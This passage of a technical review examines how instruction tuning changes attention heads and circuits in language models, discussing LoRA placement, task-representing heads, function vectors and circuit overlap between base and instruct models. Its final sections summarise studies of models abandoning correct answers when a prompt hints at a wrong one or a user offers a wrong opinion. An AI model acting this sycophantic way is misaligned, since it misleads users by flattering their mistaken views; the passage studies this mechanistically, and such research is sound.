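Pattern patching can also mislead when training changes both where a head attends and what it writes. In a related experiment, Chhabra and colleagues trained the model to give the wrong name, the one that appears twice. For one head, copying the new pattern into the original model lowered performance on the normal task, while copying the head's whole output raised it, so the pattern alone would give the wrong sign for the head's effect. They attribute the difference to the value-output weights, though changed inputs could also contribute, since the output depends on the vectors the head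 reads.

The result is hard to generalize to instruction tuning because this model learned one narrow task with one kind of answer. The task is to find a name and copy it, which suits attention heads. Apart from the first layer, the feed-forward layers contributed almost nothing before or after fine-tuning, whereas Sun and colleagues found the opposite for format instructions. The kind of component that changes the most probably depends on what the model has to learn.

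Chhabra and colleagues also examined a version of GPT-2 tuned on Dolly, a set of general instructions. The tuned model's score difference on the name task was 5.4, higher than the original model's, even though the tuning didn't target that task. For the tuned model, they report how well a small circuit accounts for the performance, but this doesn't show whether new attention patterns caused the gain.

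### Training only one kind of component

Instead of copying weights after tuning, one can restrict which weights tuning is allowed to change. Researchers usually do this with LoRA, which freezes an original weight matrix *W* and learns a correction made from two much smaller matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

The size of *B* and *A*, called the rank, limits how much the correction can store. Attaching corrections only to the feed-forward layers leaves the heads' weights unchanged.

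The clearest comparison is in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with corrections in the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or both. Attention-only training did significantly worse than feed-forward-only training, and adding attention to the feed-forward layers didn't help further. The number of trainable weights doesn't explain the gap, because on Llama-3.1-8B attention-only training with 0.25 billion trainable weights did worse than feed-forward-only training with 0.24 billion. The ranking was the same in smaller tests on reasoning examples and on math problems with a reward for correct answers.

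This is good evidence that a model can learn most of what its tuning data offers without changing its attention weights. It is weaker evidence about following instructions, because Thinking Machines measured supervised training by how well the model predicts the training text. That score also reflects style, facts and reasoning. A model could learn fewer facts, which feed-forward layers are thought to store, and still follow requests just as well.

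Safety training gives a similar result. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that, in 14-billion-parameter models, correcting only the feed-forward layers gave about the same tradeoff between safety and reasoning as correcting both feed-forward and attention layers. Changing only the up weights worked about as well as changing the whole feed-forward layer, and better on two coding tests, while changing only the down weights worked noticeably worse. This matches the ranking Sun and colleagues got on a different task by copying weights. The paper didn't test attention-only training, so it doesn't show that this would fail.

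*Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) found that attention layers were the most effective place for corrections in hybrid models, where a recurrent component does most of the sequence processing and attention has fewer parameters. The margins can be small. In one comparison with Qwen3.5-0.8B, accuracy on school math problems rose from 29.7% to 39.8% with attention-only training and to 38.3% with feed-forward-only training. On a test of everyday reasoning, feed-forward-only training scored higher, with 45.9% compared with 39.8% for attention-only training. Neither test measures instruction following.

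These experiments show where a change is sufficient, but ordinary tuning may make the change elsewhere. They also don't show which components carry the effect when the model runs. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) attached corrections only to the query, key and value weights, then intervened on the output of each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward blocks accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect on predictions and the attention blocks for 41.6%, with little variation across four datasets. The feed-forward blocks had no corrections of their own, so they were responding to changed attention output. A study that looked only at activations could easily have concluded that the feed-forward blocks had done the learning.

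Conversely, changes in the feed-forward layers can affect what unchanged heads attend to. One could test this by tuning only the feed-forward layers on instructions and then measuring how much attention the heads give to the word "translate". If the prompt and embeddings were kept the same, any rise over the base model would have to come from the vectors that the feed-forward layers pass to the heads, because the query-key weights would not have changed.

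## What task-representing heads write before and after tuning

The second of the four questions that separate reweighting from rewiring is whether tuning changes what a head writes. To answer it, researchers have looked for heads whose output represents the task, and some have compared these heads in base and instruct models.

### Heads that name the task

Some heads write a vector that corresponds to a description of the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found them with the logit lens. After its last layer, a model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an internal vector, here a single head's output, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. On the prompt "The antonym of push is", the output of one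 head in layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to "opposite" and "reverse". Yang and colleagues call heads like this one lexical task heads, and they call heads whose output decodes to the answer itself retrieval heads.

Each of 17 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into French, has a list of words that describe it. A head counts as a lexical task head if at least one of its top ten tokens is on the task's list for at least 10% of the prompts. A head with random output would almost never qualify, because ten random tokens from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would include one of 20 listed words only 0.16% of the time.

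A more serious concern is that a head could qualify as a lexical task head just by copying a word from the prompt, since "The capital city of Japan is" already contains "city". Prompts made of worked examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", never name the task. On average, 73% of the lexical task heads for a task were the same for instructions and examples, so copying can't explain most of them. Head 25 in layer 16, for example, decodes to "cities" for both kinds of prompt. It decodes to "companies" when the prompt asks which company makes a product, so it seems to represent the kind of answer the prompt calls for.

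These outputs also influence the answer. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts for a task, scaled them and inserted them into prompts that contained only a query, such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from worked examples had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. When the researchers strengthened the lexical task heads in prompts that had failed, more retrieval heads retrieved the correct answer.

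The signal is also stronger when a prompt succeeds than when it fails. More lexical task heads are active, and their output vectors are longer. Tuning could therefore improve a model's answers by strengthening this signal, without changing what the heads write. As with attention steering, this helps only up to a point. Amplifying the "Python" heads by a moderate factor made a model that was completing JavaScript code switch to Python in 90% of cases, but with a larger factor it only repeated the word "Python".

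### The same heads in base models

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All three already have lexical task heads, though for most tasks they have fewer than the instruct models. The heads in the two versions largely overlap, and their causal effects are comparable. This is the most direct evidence that task-representing heads do much the same thing before and after tuning.

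The strength of this finding depends on what "largely" means, because the summary gives no figure for the overlap. Suppose a base model has 20 lexical task heads for a task, and the instruct model has the same 20 plus 10 more. The shared heads would make up only 67% of all the distinct heads found in the two models. If the instruct model had 20 more instead of 10, this figure would fall to 50%, which is in the undecided range of the thresholds that Pandere and colleagues set, even though no head lost its function.

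The extra heads may not be new either. A head that decodes to a task word in 8% of prompts before tuning and 12% afterwards crosses the 10% threshold and counts as new, although it has only become slightly more consistent. Tuning can also change the output matrix that the logit lens uses, so the decoded words could change even if the head's output stays the same.

Copying could also raise the count of lexical task heads. If tuning makes heads attend more to the instruction, some may copy its words more strongly and so qualify. These heads would appear with instructions but not with worked examples, so comparing the increase for the two kinds of prompt would help show whether tuning creates heads that represent the task or heads that repeat its name.

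The similar causal effects show that the base model's later layers can already use the signal. The signal may still differ in strength between the two versions, because the researchers scale the outputs before inserting them. If a base head writes the same vector as its tuned counterpart at half the strength, doubling its scaling factor gives the same result.

These results also don't show that a head writes exactly the same vector in both versions, because the experiment inserts each model's own outputs back into that model. Two heads could both decode to "cities" and still differ in ways that don't appear in the top ten words. Inserting the base head's average output into the instruct model would be a stricter test. To isolate the value-output weights, that test would also need the matched inputs and attention weights described in the first section.

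### Instructions and examples use mostly different heads

A function vector combines the average outputs of a few attention heads into a single signal for a task. Earlier researchers built function vectors from worked examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson and colleagues extended the method to written instructions. To choose the heads, they ranked them by their effect, regardless of what their outputs looked like.

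For a task *t*, they take prompts that the model answers correctly and average the output of each head *h* at the last token, which gives the vector $\bar a_h^t$. They then give the model a prompt without useful information about the task, replace the head's output with this average, and measure the effect on the correct answer:

$$\text{effect}(h)=p(\text{correct}\mid \text{output of } h \text{ set to } \bar a_h^t)-p(\text{correct})$$

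For worked examples, the uninformative prompt has the answers shuffled. For instructions, Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with random tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for a different task, each chosen to be about as probable as the original. The 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks then supply the function vector:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top 20}}\bar a_h^t$$

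Adding a function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through a model can make the model perform the corresponding task when the prompt contains only a query. Function vectors derived from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

The two kinds of function vector came mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average in either model, so the two processes are related.

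This result and the 73% overlap for lexical task heads concern different heads, so they need not conflict. Yang and colleagues found that few of the top 20 function vector heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were also lexical task heads. The model seems to represent a task in at least two forms. One consists of words and is mostly shared between instructions and examples, while the other depends more on how the prompt presents the task.

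Davidson and colleagues also compared base and instruct models. They write that tuning moved the instruction heads closer to the example heads, but they also found the same number of shared heads in both versions, which seems to contradict this.

"Closer" refers to the average layer. In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than the example heads. After tuning, the average depths were almost identical. The two sets may still have no head in common, because each layer contains many heads. For instance, if the example heads are in layers 12, 14 and 16, the important instruction heads could change from ones in layers 16, 18 and 20 to different heads in layers 12, 14 and 16.

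A head can't move to another layer, so the average depth can only change if different heads enter the top 20. At least some of the most important instruction heads must therefore differ between the base and instruct models. This is a sign of rewiring under the first of the four questions, and Davidson and colleagues suggest that tuning introduces another way to infer a task from an instruction.

The rankings may also differ for simpler reasons. Individual instruction heads have small effects, so slight changes in strength can reorder them. The researchers also left out tasks that a model couldn't perform well enough. Base models follow instructions less reliably, so their ranking may come from a different set of tasks. The counts of 7 and 4 don't help here, because they compare two kinds of prompt within one model, not instruction heads before and after tuning.

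The heads that instructions and examples share seem to have changed little. Their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were no more alike in the instruct models than in the base models. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed function vectors, using the heads found with one kind of prompt and their outputs on the other. In most tests, instruction heads with outputs from examples did better than the reverse. Instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, which base models can already do. But this advantage didn't hold in one of the two tests on base models, so it is weak evidence about what the heads did before tuning.

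Transferring function vectors between models gives clearer evidence of reuse. When Davidson and colleagues added each instruct model's vectors to its base model, accuracy in three base models rose almost to the level the vectors produce in the instruct models. The later layers of these base models could already use the vectors, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment with an added direction. In the Llama-3.2 models, however, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly reduced accuracy.

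The study also tested OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released a version after each stage of tuning. Function vectors from instructions became more effective after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from sample responses, and improved further after preference training. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

### A representation at the end of the instruction

Function vectors come from the last token of the prompt, after the model has read both the instruction and the query. Bigoulaeva and colleagues looked for a representation that forms before the query begins. They used the base, supervised fine-tuned, and preference-trained versions of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models.

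Some of the tasks come in pairs that use the same queries with different instructions. Given an adjective, the model has to produce either the antonym or the comparative form, and given an animal, it has to either name its typical color or say whether it can fly. Four more tasks come from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models.

The researchers ran the model on the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, which was always a full stop or a colon. A punctuation mark contains no information about the task, so any task information there must have come from earlier words through attention heads. They then ran the model on a filler token followed by the query, and replaced the filler's vector with the saved one at one or two layers. If this makes the correct answer more likely, the saved vector encodes the instruction.

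In all three versions, the saved vector moved the correct answer up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the effect was concentrated in certain layers. For the flying task in the smaller models, the best combinations included layers 3 and 4 and layers 3 and 7. Patching these layers individually did much less. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call this superadditivity, because the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects:

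$$f(\text{both layers}) > f(\text{first layer}) + f(\text{second layer})$$

Part of the reason could be how they measure success. Their main measure is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct answer is the model's first choice, 0.5 if it is the second, and 0.1 if it is the tenth. This measure can make two ordinary, additive effects look superadditive. In the following invented example, each patch raises the answer's score by 2:

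| Layers patched | Rise in the answer's score | Rank | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 7 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |

Each patch alone raises the reciprocal rank by 0.08, but together they raise it by 0.98. Using reciprocal rank as the measure can't fully explain this difference, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that the combined effect on the raw scores also exceeded the sum of the separate effects.

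This is probably because the query tokens read the instruction's position at several depths. If researchers patch only layer 7, the earlier layers read only the filler. If they patch only layer 3, the vector is correct at first, but later layers update it without access to the instruction's words, so it may have drifted from the original by layer 7. Patching both layers provides the correct vector at both depths. If the model needs two successive readings to find the answer, either patch alone will have little effect.

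The base models also showed superadditivity, so Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning refines this kind of representation rather than changing its nature. The two tuned versions relied on similar groups of layers, which differed from the base model's, and their effects were spread over more layers. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the tuned versions also gained more from the patches than the base model did, but the smaller models showed no consistent difference.

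### Does the instruction select a pathway?

Bigoulaeva and colleagues make the stronger claim that only tuning enables this representation to select which later pathway processes the query. If the link from the representation to the pathways is new, it is the strongest evidence for rewiring among the studies of task representations.

The effects of different layers aren't additive, so the researchers used locally linear maps, which don't treat each component's contribution separately. In a network whose neurons are either on or off, each input determines which ones are on. If that pattern and the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of the computation amounts to multiplying by one matrix. Another input may turn on different neurons and give a different matrix. This description is only approximate for smooth activation functions such as GELU. The model therefore contains many possible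 functions, and the researchers looked for the subset that a given prompt uses. If the same query goes through different functions when the instruction changes, the instruction has selected a pathway.

A model can follow instructions without selecting pathways in this sense. Suppose it always computes everything it knows about an animal, and the instruction only adds a bonus to one type of answer. For the query "raven", the scores might look like this:

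| Possible answer | Score from "raven" | With the color instruction | With the flying instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| green | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| no | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The model answers both questions correctly, although it processes "raven" the same way each time. If the instruction selected a pathway instead, the color instruction would activate the part of the model that finds the animal's color, and the part that determines whether it can fly would contribute little.

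A base model's success on these tasks therefore doesn't show that it selects pathways, and neither does the effect of its patched instruction vector, since a fixed bonus could produce both. Synonyms and antonyms would make a harder test. When the instruction changes from synonym to antonym, the best answer for "hot" might change from "warm" to "cold", while the best answer for "cool" might change from "cold" to "warm". A fixed bonus can't produce these opposite changes, so a base model that handled both words would need some interaction between the instruction and the query.

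Bigoulaeva and colleagues call tuning "indispensable" for this ability, which implies that the base model lacks it. The patching results support only the weaker claim that the base model forms a representation that already influences its answers, and that in the larger models this influence grows with tuning. The claim that selection is absent before tuning therefore depends entirely on the pathway analysis.

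To tell whether a base model doesn't select pathways by task or does so only weakly, we need to know how much its pathways vary for reasons unrelated to the task. Two wordings of the same instruction, for example, will activate slightly different neurons. If changing the task alters the base model's pathways no more than rewording does, selection is absent or too weak for the method to detect. If it alters them more than rewording does, but less than it does in the instruct model, tuning has strengthened an existing ability. The test should use instructions that the base model follows, since otherwise a lack of selection might only show that it can't do the task.

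Even a clear result would cover only eight tasks and one family of models. In the patching tests, Yang and colleagues found that lexical task heads influenced the answer about as much in base models as in instruct models. If these heads influence the answer by controlling the retrieval heads, as the experiments on instruct models suggest, the base models of Llama, Qwen and Gemma already link the representation of a task to the components that carry it out. This link may differ in kind from the one in OLMo-2, but it makes it less likely that base models lack selection entirely.

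### One mechanism or many

*How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026) argues that models have no single mechanism for following instructions that tuning could have strengthened. The paper examines the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on nine tasks. Some tasks restrict the form of a response, such as writing a sentence of exactly four words or describing something in JSON. Others concern its content or style, such as writing a positive review or a formal text.

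Small classifiers called probes were trained to predict from a model's internal vectors whether a response follows its instruction. Each specialist probe was trained on one task, and a general probe was trained on all nine. If the model had a common signal for compliance, the general probe should do about as well as the specialists.

| Model | Average of the nine specialist probes | General probe |
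|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71% | 63% |

The general probe does worse in every model, but the gaps are modest and don't settle whether the tasks have something in common. A probe trained on nine tasks has to fit more varied data, so it might do worse even if the tasks did share something. It could also do well by combining nine unrelated signals.

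Rocchetti and Ferrara tested probes trained on one task on tasks they had not seen, and found that the probes sometimes worked on related tasks but often failed on others. Probes detected compliance with character-count, word-count, JSON and excluded-word instructions with over 90% accuracy within the first layers, while their accuracy for sentiment, topic, toxicity and formality peaked in later layers.

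In another test, the researchers removed from the model's vectors all the directions that a linear probe for one task could use, and measured how much this hurt the probe for another task:

$$\text{normalized drop}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before}-0.5}$$

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives a drop of 0.5, because the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. Large drops were rare and often went in only one direction. In Llama, for example, the topic probe depended on information about sentiment and excluded words. Removing the general probe's directions did little harm to most of the specialist probes. The test doesn't measure whether the model's responses change, so it shows only what the probes rely on and not what the model uses.

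Rocchetti and Ferrara also conclude that models monitor compliance while they write and don't plan it in advance, but their experiment may not be able to detect planning. The probes' accuracy was close to 50%, the level of guessing, before a response began and rose to between 85% and 95% during the response. The data pair prompts with suitable and unsuitable responses. If the same prompts precede both kinds, the model's internal state before the response is identical for both, and no probe can do better than guess, whether or not the model planned ahead.

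The probes may detect features that are not specific to instructions. A probe for JSON could succeed by detecting braces, and a probe for toxicity by detecting insults, even if nobody had asked for or forbidden either. To check, the researchers measured the same signals in open-ended text without an instruction. The signals were mostly weak in Llama, but in Qwen they were often stronger than in the responses to instructions, which suggests that the Qwen probes picked up general features of language.

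The study is therefore good evidence against a single signal that marks every successful response, but the model may still use the same heads to identify what the user wants. Davidson and colleagues chose function vector heads because they help across many tasks, and each of these heads writes a different vector for each task. The head that decodes to "cities" for one prompt and "companies" for another behaves similarly. Tuning could strengthen heads like these and improve many kinds of instruction following at once, even if checking for commas and writing a positive review depend on different parts of the model.

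## Whether the same heads and connections carry the behavior

A head can produce the same output before and after tuning but stop contributing to a behavior, because other heads replace it or later components stop using its output. Researchers look for these changes by mapping the circuit behind a behavior in both the base and tuned models. The circuit consists of the heads and other components that matter (the nodes) and the connections between them (the edges). Most of these comparisons concern behaviors such as remembering where an object is or accepting a false statement, so they are only indirect evidence about heads that attend to instructions.

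### Objects in boxes

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested how models keep track of objects. Each prompt places seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers compared LLaMA-7B with Vicuna and with Goat and FLoat, two versions tuned on arithmetic. Arithmetic tuning raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, although the training data had nothing to do with boxes.

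To map the circuit in LLaMA, they replaced the signal along one path at a time with the signal from an unrelated prompt, and kept the paths whose replacement reduced the model's performance the most. This identified 72 heads in four groups. The first group appears to gather information within each statement. The second works out the position of the right box in the list, the third carries that position to the end of the prompt, and the fourth uses the position to attend to the object and copy it.

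They then ran each model with only these 72 heads working normally, replacing the output of every other head with its average and leaving the feed-forward layers on. They also mapped Goat separately, found 175 heads, and repeated the test with those.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | LLaMA's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna | conversations | 67% | 65% | 76% |
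| Goat | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 79% |

LLaMA's circuit recovers 88% to 97% of the tuned models' accuracy, while random sets of the same size score at most 1%. The circuit's 72 heads score 73% in Goat, up from 66% in LLaMA, which accounts for 7 of the 16 points that tuning gained. Some of those 7 points may come from the tuned feed-forward layers.

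Goat's circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in LLaMA's circuit plus 121 others, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that tuning inserted additional components. The last column of the table suggests a different explanation. With only Goat's 175 heads working normally, the untuned LLaMA scores 77%, which closes 11 points of the 16-point gap, so the additional heads could already do useful work before tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining heads in LLaMA work against the right answer, and tuning may have reduced their influence. The circuit sizes also depend partly on the researchers' choice to start with 90 candidate heads in LLaMA and 200 in Goat before removing those that contributed little.

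The heads in each group kept their function in all the tuned models. Copying the last group's output from a tuned model into LLaMA raised LLaMA's accuracy to the tuned model's level. A copied output includes improvements from earlier components, so this result doesn't show which components caused the gain.

Of the three models, only Vicuna was tuned on conversations, and its accuracy hardly changed. This shows that chat tuning can leave an unrelated circuit intact, but not what happens to a circuit when chat tuning changes the behavior that circuit supports.

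### Arithmetic tuning and changed edges

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies had used tasks the models could already do, where tuning would be expected to build on the existing circuit. They chose arithmetic problems on which small models fail. Tuning all the weights of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia raised its accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction up to 300, and from 16% to 92% on number sequences.

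They scored edges with a method called edge attribution patching. It takes two prompts with different answers, measures how the signal along an edge differs between them, and multiplies this difference by the output's sensitivity to that signal. The 5% of edges with the highest scores formed the circuit. The researchers repeated this at several points during training and computed an average rate of change:

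$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\text{number of nodes or edges that changed from checkpoint } t \text{ to } t+1}{\text{number in the initial circuit}}$$

On the three tasks the paper presents in most detail, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. The pattern also held for two larger models, of 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and for several tuning methods. Wang and colleagues conclude that tuning forms new circuits mainly by changing edges.

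Part of this difference arises because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so a head with 20 edges can lose 19 and still count as an unchanged node. The rate also counts an edge twice if it drops out of the top 5% and later returns. As with the word pairs in the verb study, some turnover near the cutoff would occur even if tuning created no connections.

Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small corrections to the model, and gave more capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed the most. On addition and subtraction up to 300, the model reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the extra capacity. For sequences, the figures were 92.2% and 81.7%. These results suggest that edge changes identify layers where training has a lot to change, but they don't show whether those layers need the capacity to strengthen existing connections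 or to create new ones.

This result may not apply to instruction tuning. The base models in this study could hardly do the task, whereas base models can already follow some instructions and form representations of tasks before instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues also trained each model on a single kind of problem, which makes it more likely to specialize.

### Prompts that contradict a known fact

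Pandere and colleagues compared the circuits behind a behavior that instruction tuning changes a great deal. They gave the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B prompts that contradict a known fact. A terse prompt reads "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The model can continue with the false answer in the prompt or the true one from pretraining. A longer version makes the same false claim in a passage with invented supporting details. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

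| Model | Terse, base | Terse, instruct | Passage, base | Passage, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100.0% | 87.8% |
| Gemma | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to accept a short false statement, but a passage could still easily persuade them. Only Qwen became noticeably more resistant to passages, and it still accepted 88% of them. Pandere and colleagues interpret this pattern as skepticism towards unsupported claims.

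A simpler explanation for part of the fall may be that instruct models copy less, which would fit the earlier finding that they benefit less from repeated words. In the terse prompt, the second sentence repeats the first word for word up to the answer, so a model that continues repeated patterns will output "basketball" however credible the claim is. The passages differ from the terse prompts in more than credibility, because they contain the false answer three to five times and end in a question-and-answer format. Stating the false claim once, in words that the final sentence doesn't repeat, would help separate skepticism from weaker copying.

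### What the overlap scores mean

For each model, the researchers ranked the heads by how far a small change in a head's output moves the model from one answer to the other. They took the ten strongest heads that favor the prompt's answer (context heads) and the ten strongest that favor the remembered answer (memory heads). They also listed the 50 strongest edges, for the terse prompts only. For two lists with *k* entries each and *m* in common, the overlap score from the first section is

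$$J=\frac{m}{2k-m}$$

The score falls quickly as entries differ, because each mismatch reduces the number of shared entries and lengthens the combined list. For two lists of ten heads, a score of 0.82 means they share nine heads, and 0.67 means they share eight. For two lists of 50 edges, 0.39 means they share 28.

| Model | Context heads shared, of 10 | Memory heads shared, of 10 | Average head overlap | Edges shared, of 50 | Edge overlap |
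|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 9 | 8 | 0.74 | 38 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 8 | 7 | 0.60 | 28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 9 | 9 | 0.82 | 35 | 0.54 |

Pandere and colleagues classify all three results as gating because head overlap exceeds 0.6. Qwen barely qualifies, with an average of 0.603 before rounding, and one fewer shared head on either list would have put it in the undecided range. Llama is the only model whose edges also count as preserved, and its 38 shared edges are the fewest that would score above 0.6.

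Qwen's overlap score depends on the list used. When context and memory heads are ranked together, nine of the top ten are the same (0.82), but only 14 of the top 20 are (0.54). On the longer passages, all of the top ten are the same. The general finding that most of the important heads stay important holds up well, but a label that depends on one head or one edge isn't very informative.

The overlaps are also far above chance, since two random lists of ten from Llama's 672 heads would share 0.15 heads on average. But two versions of one model were likely to be related anyway, so this is an easy test to pass. Measuring how much one model's list changes when only the prompts change would be more informative.

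### A rule that can't find rewired connections

Under Pandere and colleagues' rule, changed edges can't rule out gating. Suppose tuning kept all ten heads but replaced all 50 edges between components, so that a head that used to promote the prompt's answer now fed a head that suppresses that answer. This would still count as gating, with rewired edges. Researchers who use this rule therefore can't discover the kind of change that Wang and colleagues reported, however large it is.

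Edge scores depend heavily on how many edges are compared, which is a reason to give heads priority. With the ten strongest edges, each of the three models keeps eight, for a score of 0.67. With the 1,000 strongest, the scores fall to between 0.35 and 0.47. (The paper says this would count as low overlap, but its threshold for low is 0.3.) A verdict that relied on edges could therefore change with an arbitrary choice of cutoff. This is a reason to call the verdict on edges uncertain, but it doesn't justify excluding edges from the main verdict entirely.

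The edge scores are more useful than the label for judging whether heads connect to the same components. Qwen's instruct list has 22 edges that are missing from its base list. The two lists together contain 72 different edges, and 65 of these push the answer in the same direction in both models. Across all edges, the two models' rankings correlate at about 0.7. This suggests that most of the 22 connections already existed in the base model and became stronger relative to others. One could confirm this by checking whether their scores in the base model were clearly above zero, or by computing the link between each pair of heads directly from their weights.

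The rule would also classify the box task result as rewiring, although Prakash and colleagues present it as evidence that tuning preserves circuits. LLaMA's circuit has 72 heads and Goat's has 175, with 54 in common, so the overlap is 54 divided by 193, or 0.28, which is below the 0.3 cutoff. Even if Goat's circuit had contained all of LLaMA's heads, the overlap would have been only 0.41, because Goat's circuit is much larger. When circuits differ in size, it is clearer to report the share of the base model's heads that remain in the tuned model's circuit, which is 75% here.

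### Does the behavior change because these heads changed?

The changed behavior could still come from the heads' inputs or from components outside the circuit. Pandere and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the heads themselves shifted towards memory, but one is weaker than it appears.

They scored each head's role by how strongly its output pulls towards each answer:

$$S=\frac{\text{pull to prompt's answer}-\text{pull to remembered answer}}{|\text{pull to prompt's answer}|+|\text{pull to remembered answer}|}$$

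A score of +1 means that the head favors only the prompt's answer, and −1 that it favors only the remembered one. Two or three heads in each family switched which answer they favored, and the average score hardly changed. This is good evidence that most heads kept their roles. But the score doesn't measure strength, so a head with a pull of 3 toward the prompt's answer and 1 toward the remembered one scores 0.5, as does a head with pulls of 6 and 2. In Qwen, the average score moved by 0.003 towards the prompt's answer, while the model's acceptance of false statements fell by 42.5 percentage points, so the role scores don't explain the change in behavior.

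The ablations are stronger evidence. Pandere and colleagues amplified or suppressed the context heads and the memory heads in six ways in each of the six models, and the behavior moved in the predicted direction in all 36 cases. They put the probability of this happening by chance at one in 2³⁶, or about one in 69 billion. That calculation treats the cases as 36 independent coin flips, but amplifying a set of heads and suppressing the same set is nearly the same test run in opposite directions, and the researchers had selected the heads by a measure that predicts the direction. Their comparison with random heads from the same layers is a better check. Intervening on those heads changed the rate of false answers by at most 3 points on average.

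The size of the effects makes it possible to compare the two versions of each model:

| Model | False answers before | Fall with five context heads suppressed | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 67.5% | 31 points | 46% |
| Llama, instruct | 26.3% | 10 points | 38% |
| Qwen, base | 64.5% | 41 points | 64% |
| Qwen, instruct | 22.0% | 12 points | 55% |
| Gemma, base | 87.0% | 83 points | 95% |
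| Gemma, instruct | 36.9% | 34 points | 92% |

Measured in points, the context heads seem to matter much less after tuning, but their effect as a share of each model's false answers is nearly the same. This fits the idea that the heads still serve the same function in a model that shows the behavior less often overall. In Llama, though, disabling these heads shrinks the gap between the base and instruct versions only from 41 to about 20 points, so roughly half of the difference seems to depend on something else. In Gemma the gap almost disappears, but both versions are then close to zero, which leaves little room for a gap.

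Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied how models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, replacing the output of eight heads with their output from the prompt without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers, compared with at most 8% for random heads. The researchers then copied the base model's query and output weights for such heads into instruct models, which still followed hints almost as often as before. In one model they also copied the key and value weights, which the weight patching experiments described earlier had left out, and the result was the same.

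This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that critical heads can depend on changes made elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues report that swapping attention patterns between two successive versions of a model, in the layers just below these heads, moved each version most of the way towards the other's behavior. The same heads can thus carry a changed behavior without changing much themselves.

### Opinions from the user

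*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, mentioned in the first section, provides the within-model comparison needed to interpret overlap scores. It examined multiple-choice questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers correctly until the user offers a wrong answer as their opinion. For each head, the researchers replaced its last-token output in the prompt with the opinion with its output from a prompt without the opinion, then measured how much of the shift in the answer this undid.

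They repeated the test with open questions, with opinions stated in a second turn, and with opinions that describe an answer instead of naming it. They also tried a reply that expresses doubt without proposing an answer ("Are you sure?"). Each time, they compared the ten strongest early heads with those from the original test.

| Comparison with the original test | Early heads shared, of 10 | Overlap score |
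|---|---|---|
| Open questions instead of multiple choice | 8 | 0.67 |
| Opinion in a second turn | 8 | 0.67 |
| Opinion describes the answer | 8 | 0.67 |
| Doubt without an answer | 4 | 0.25 |

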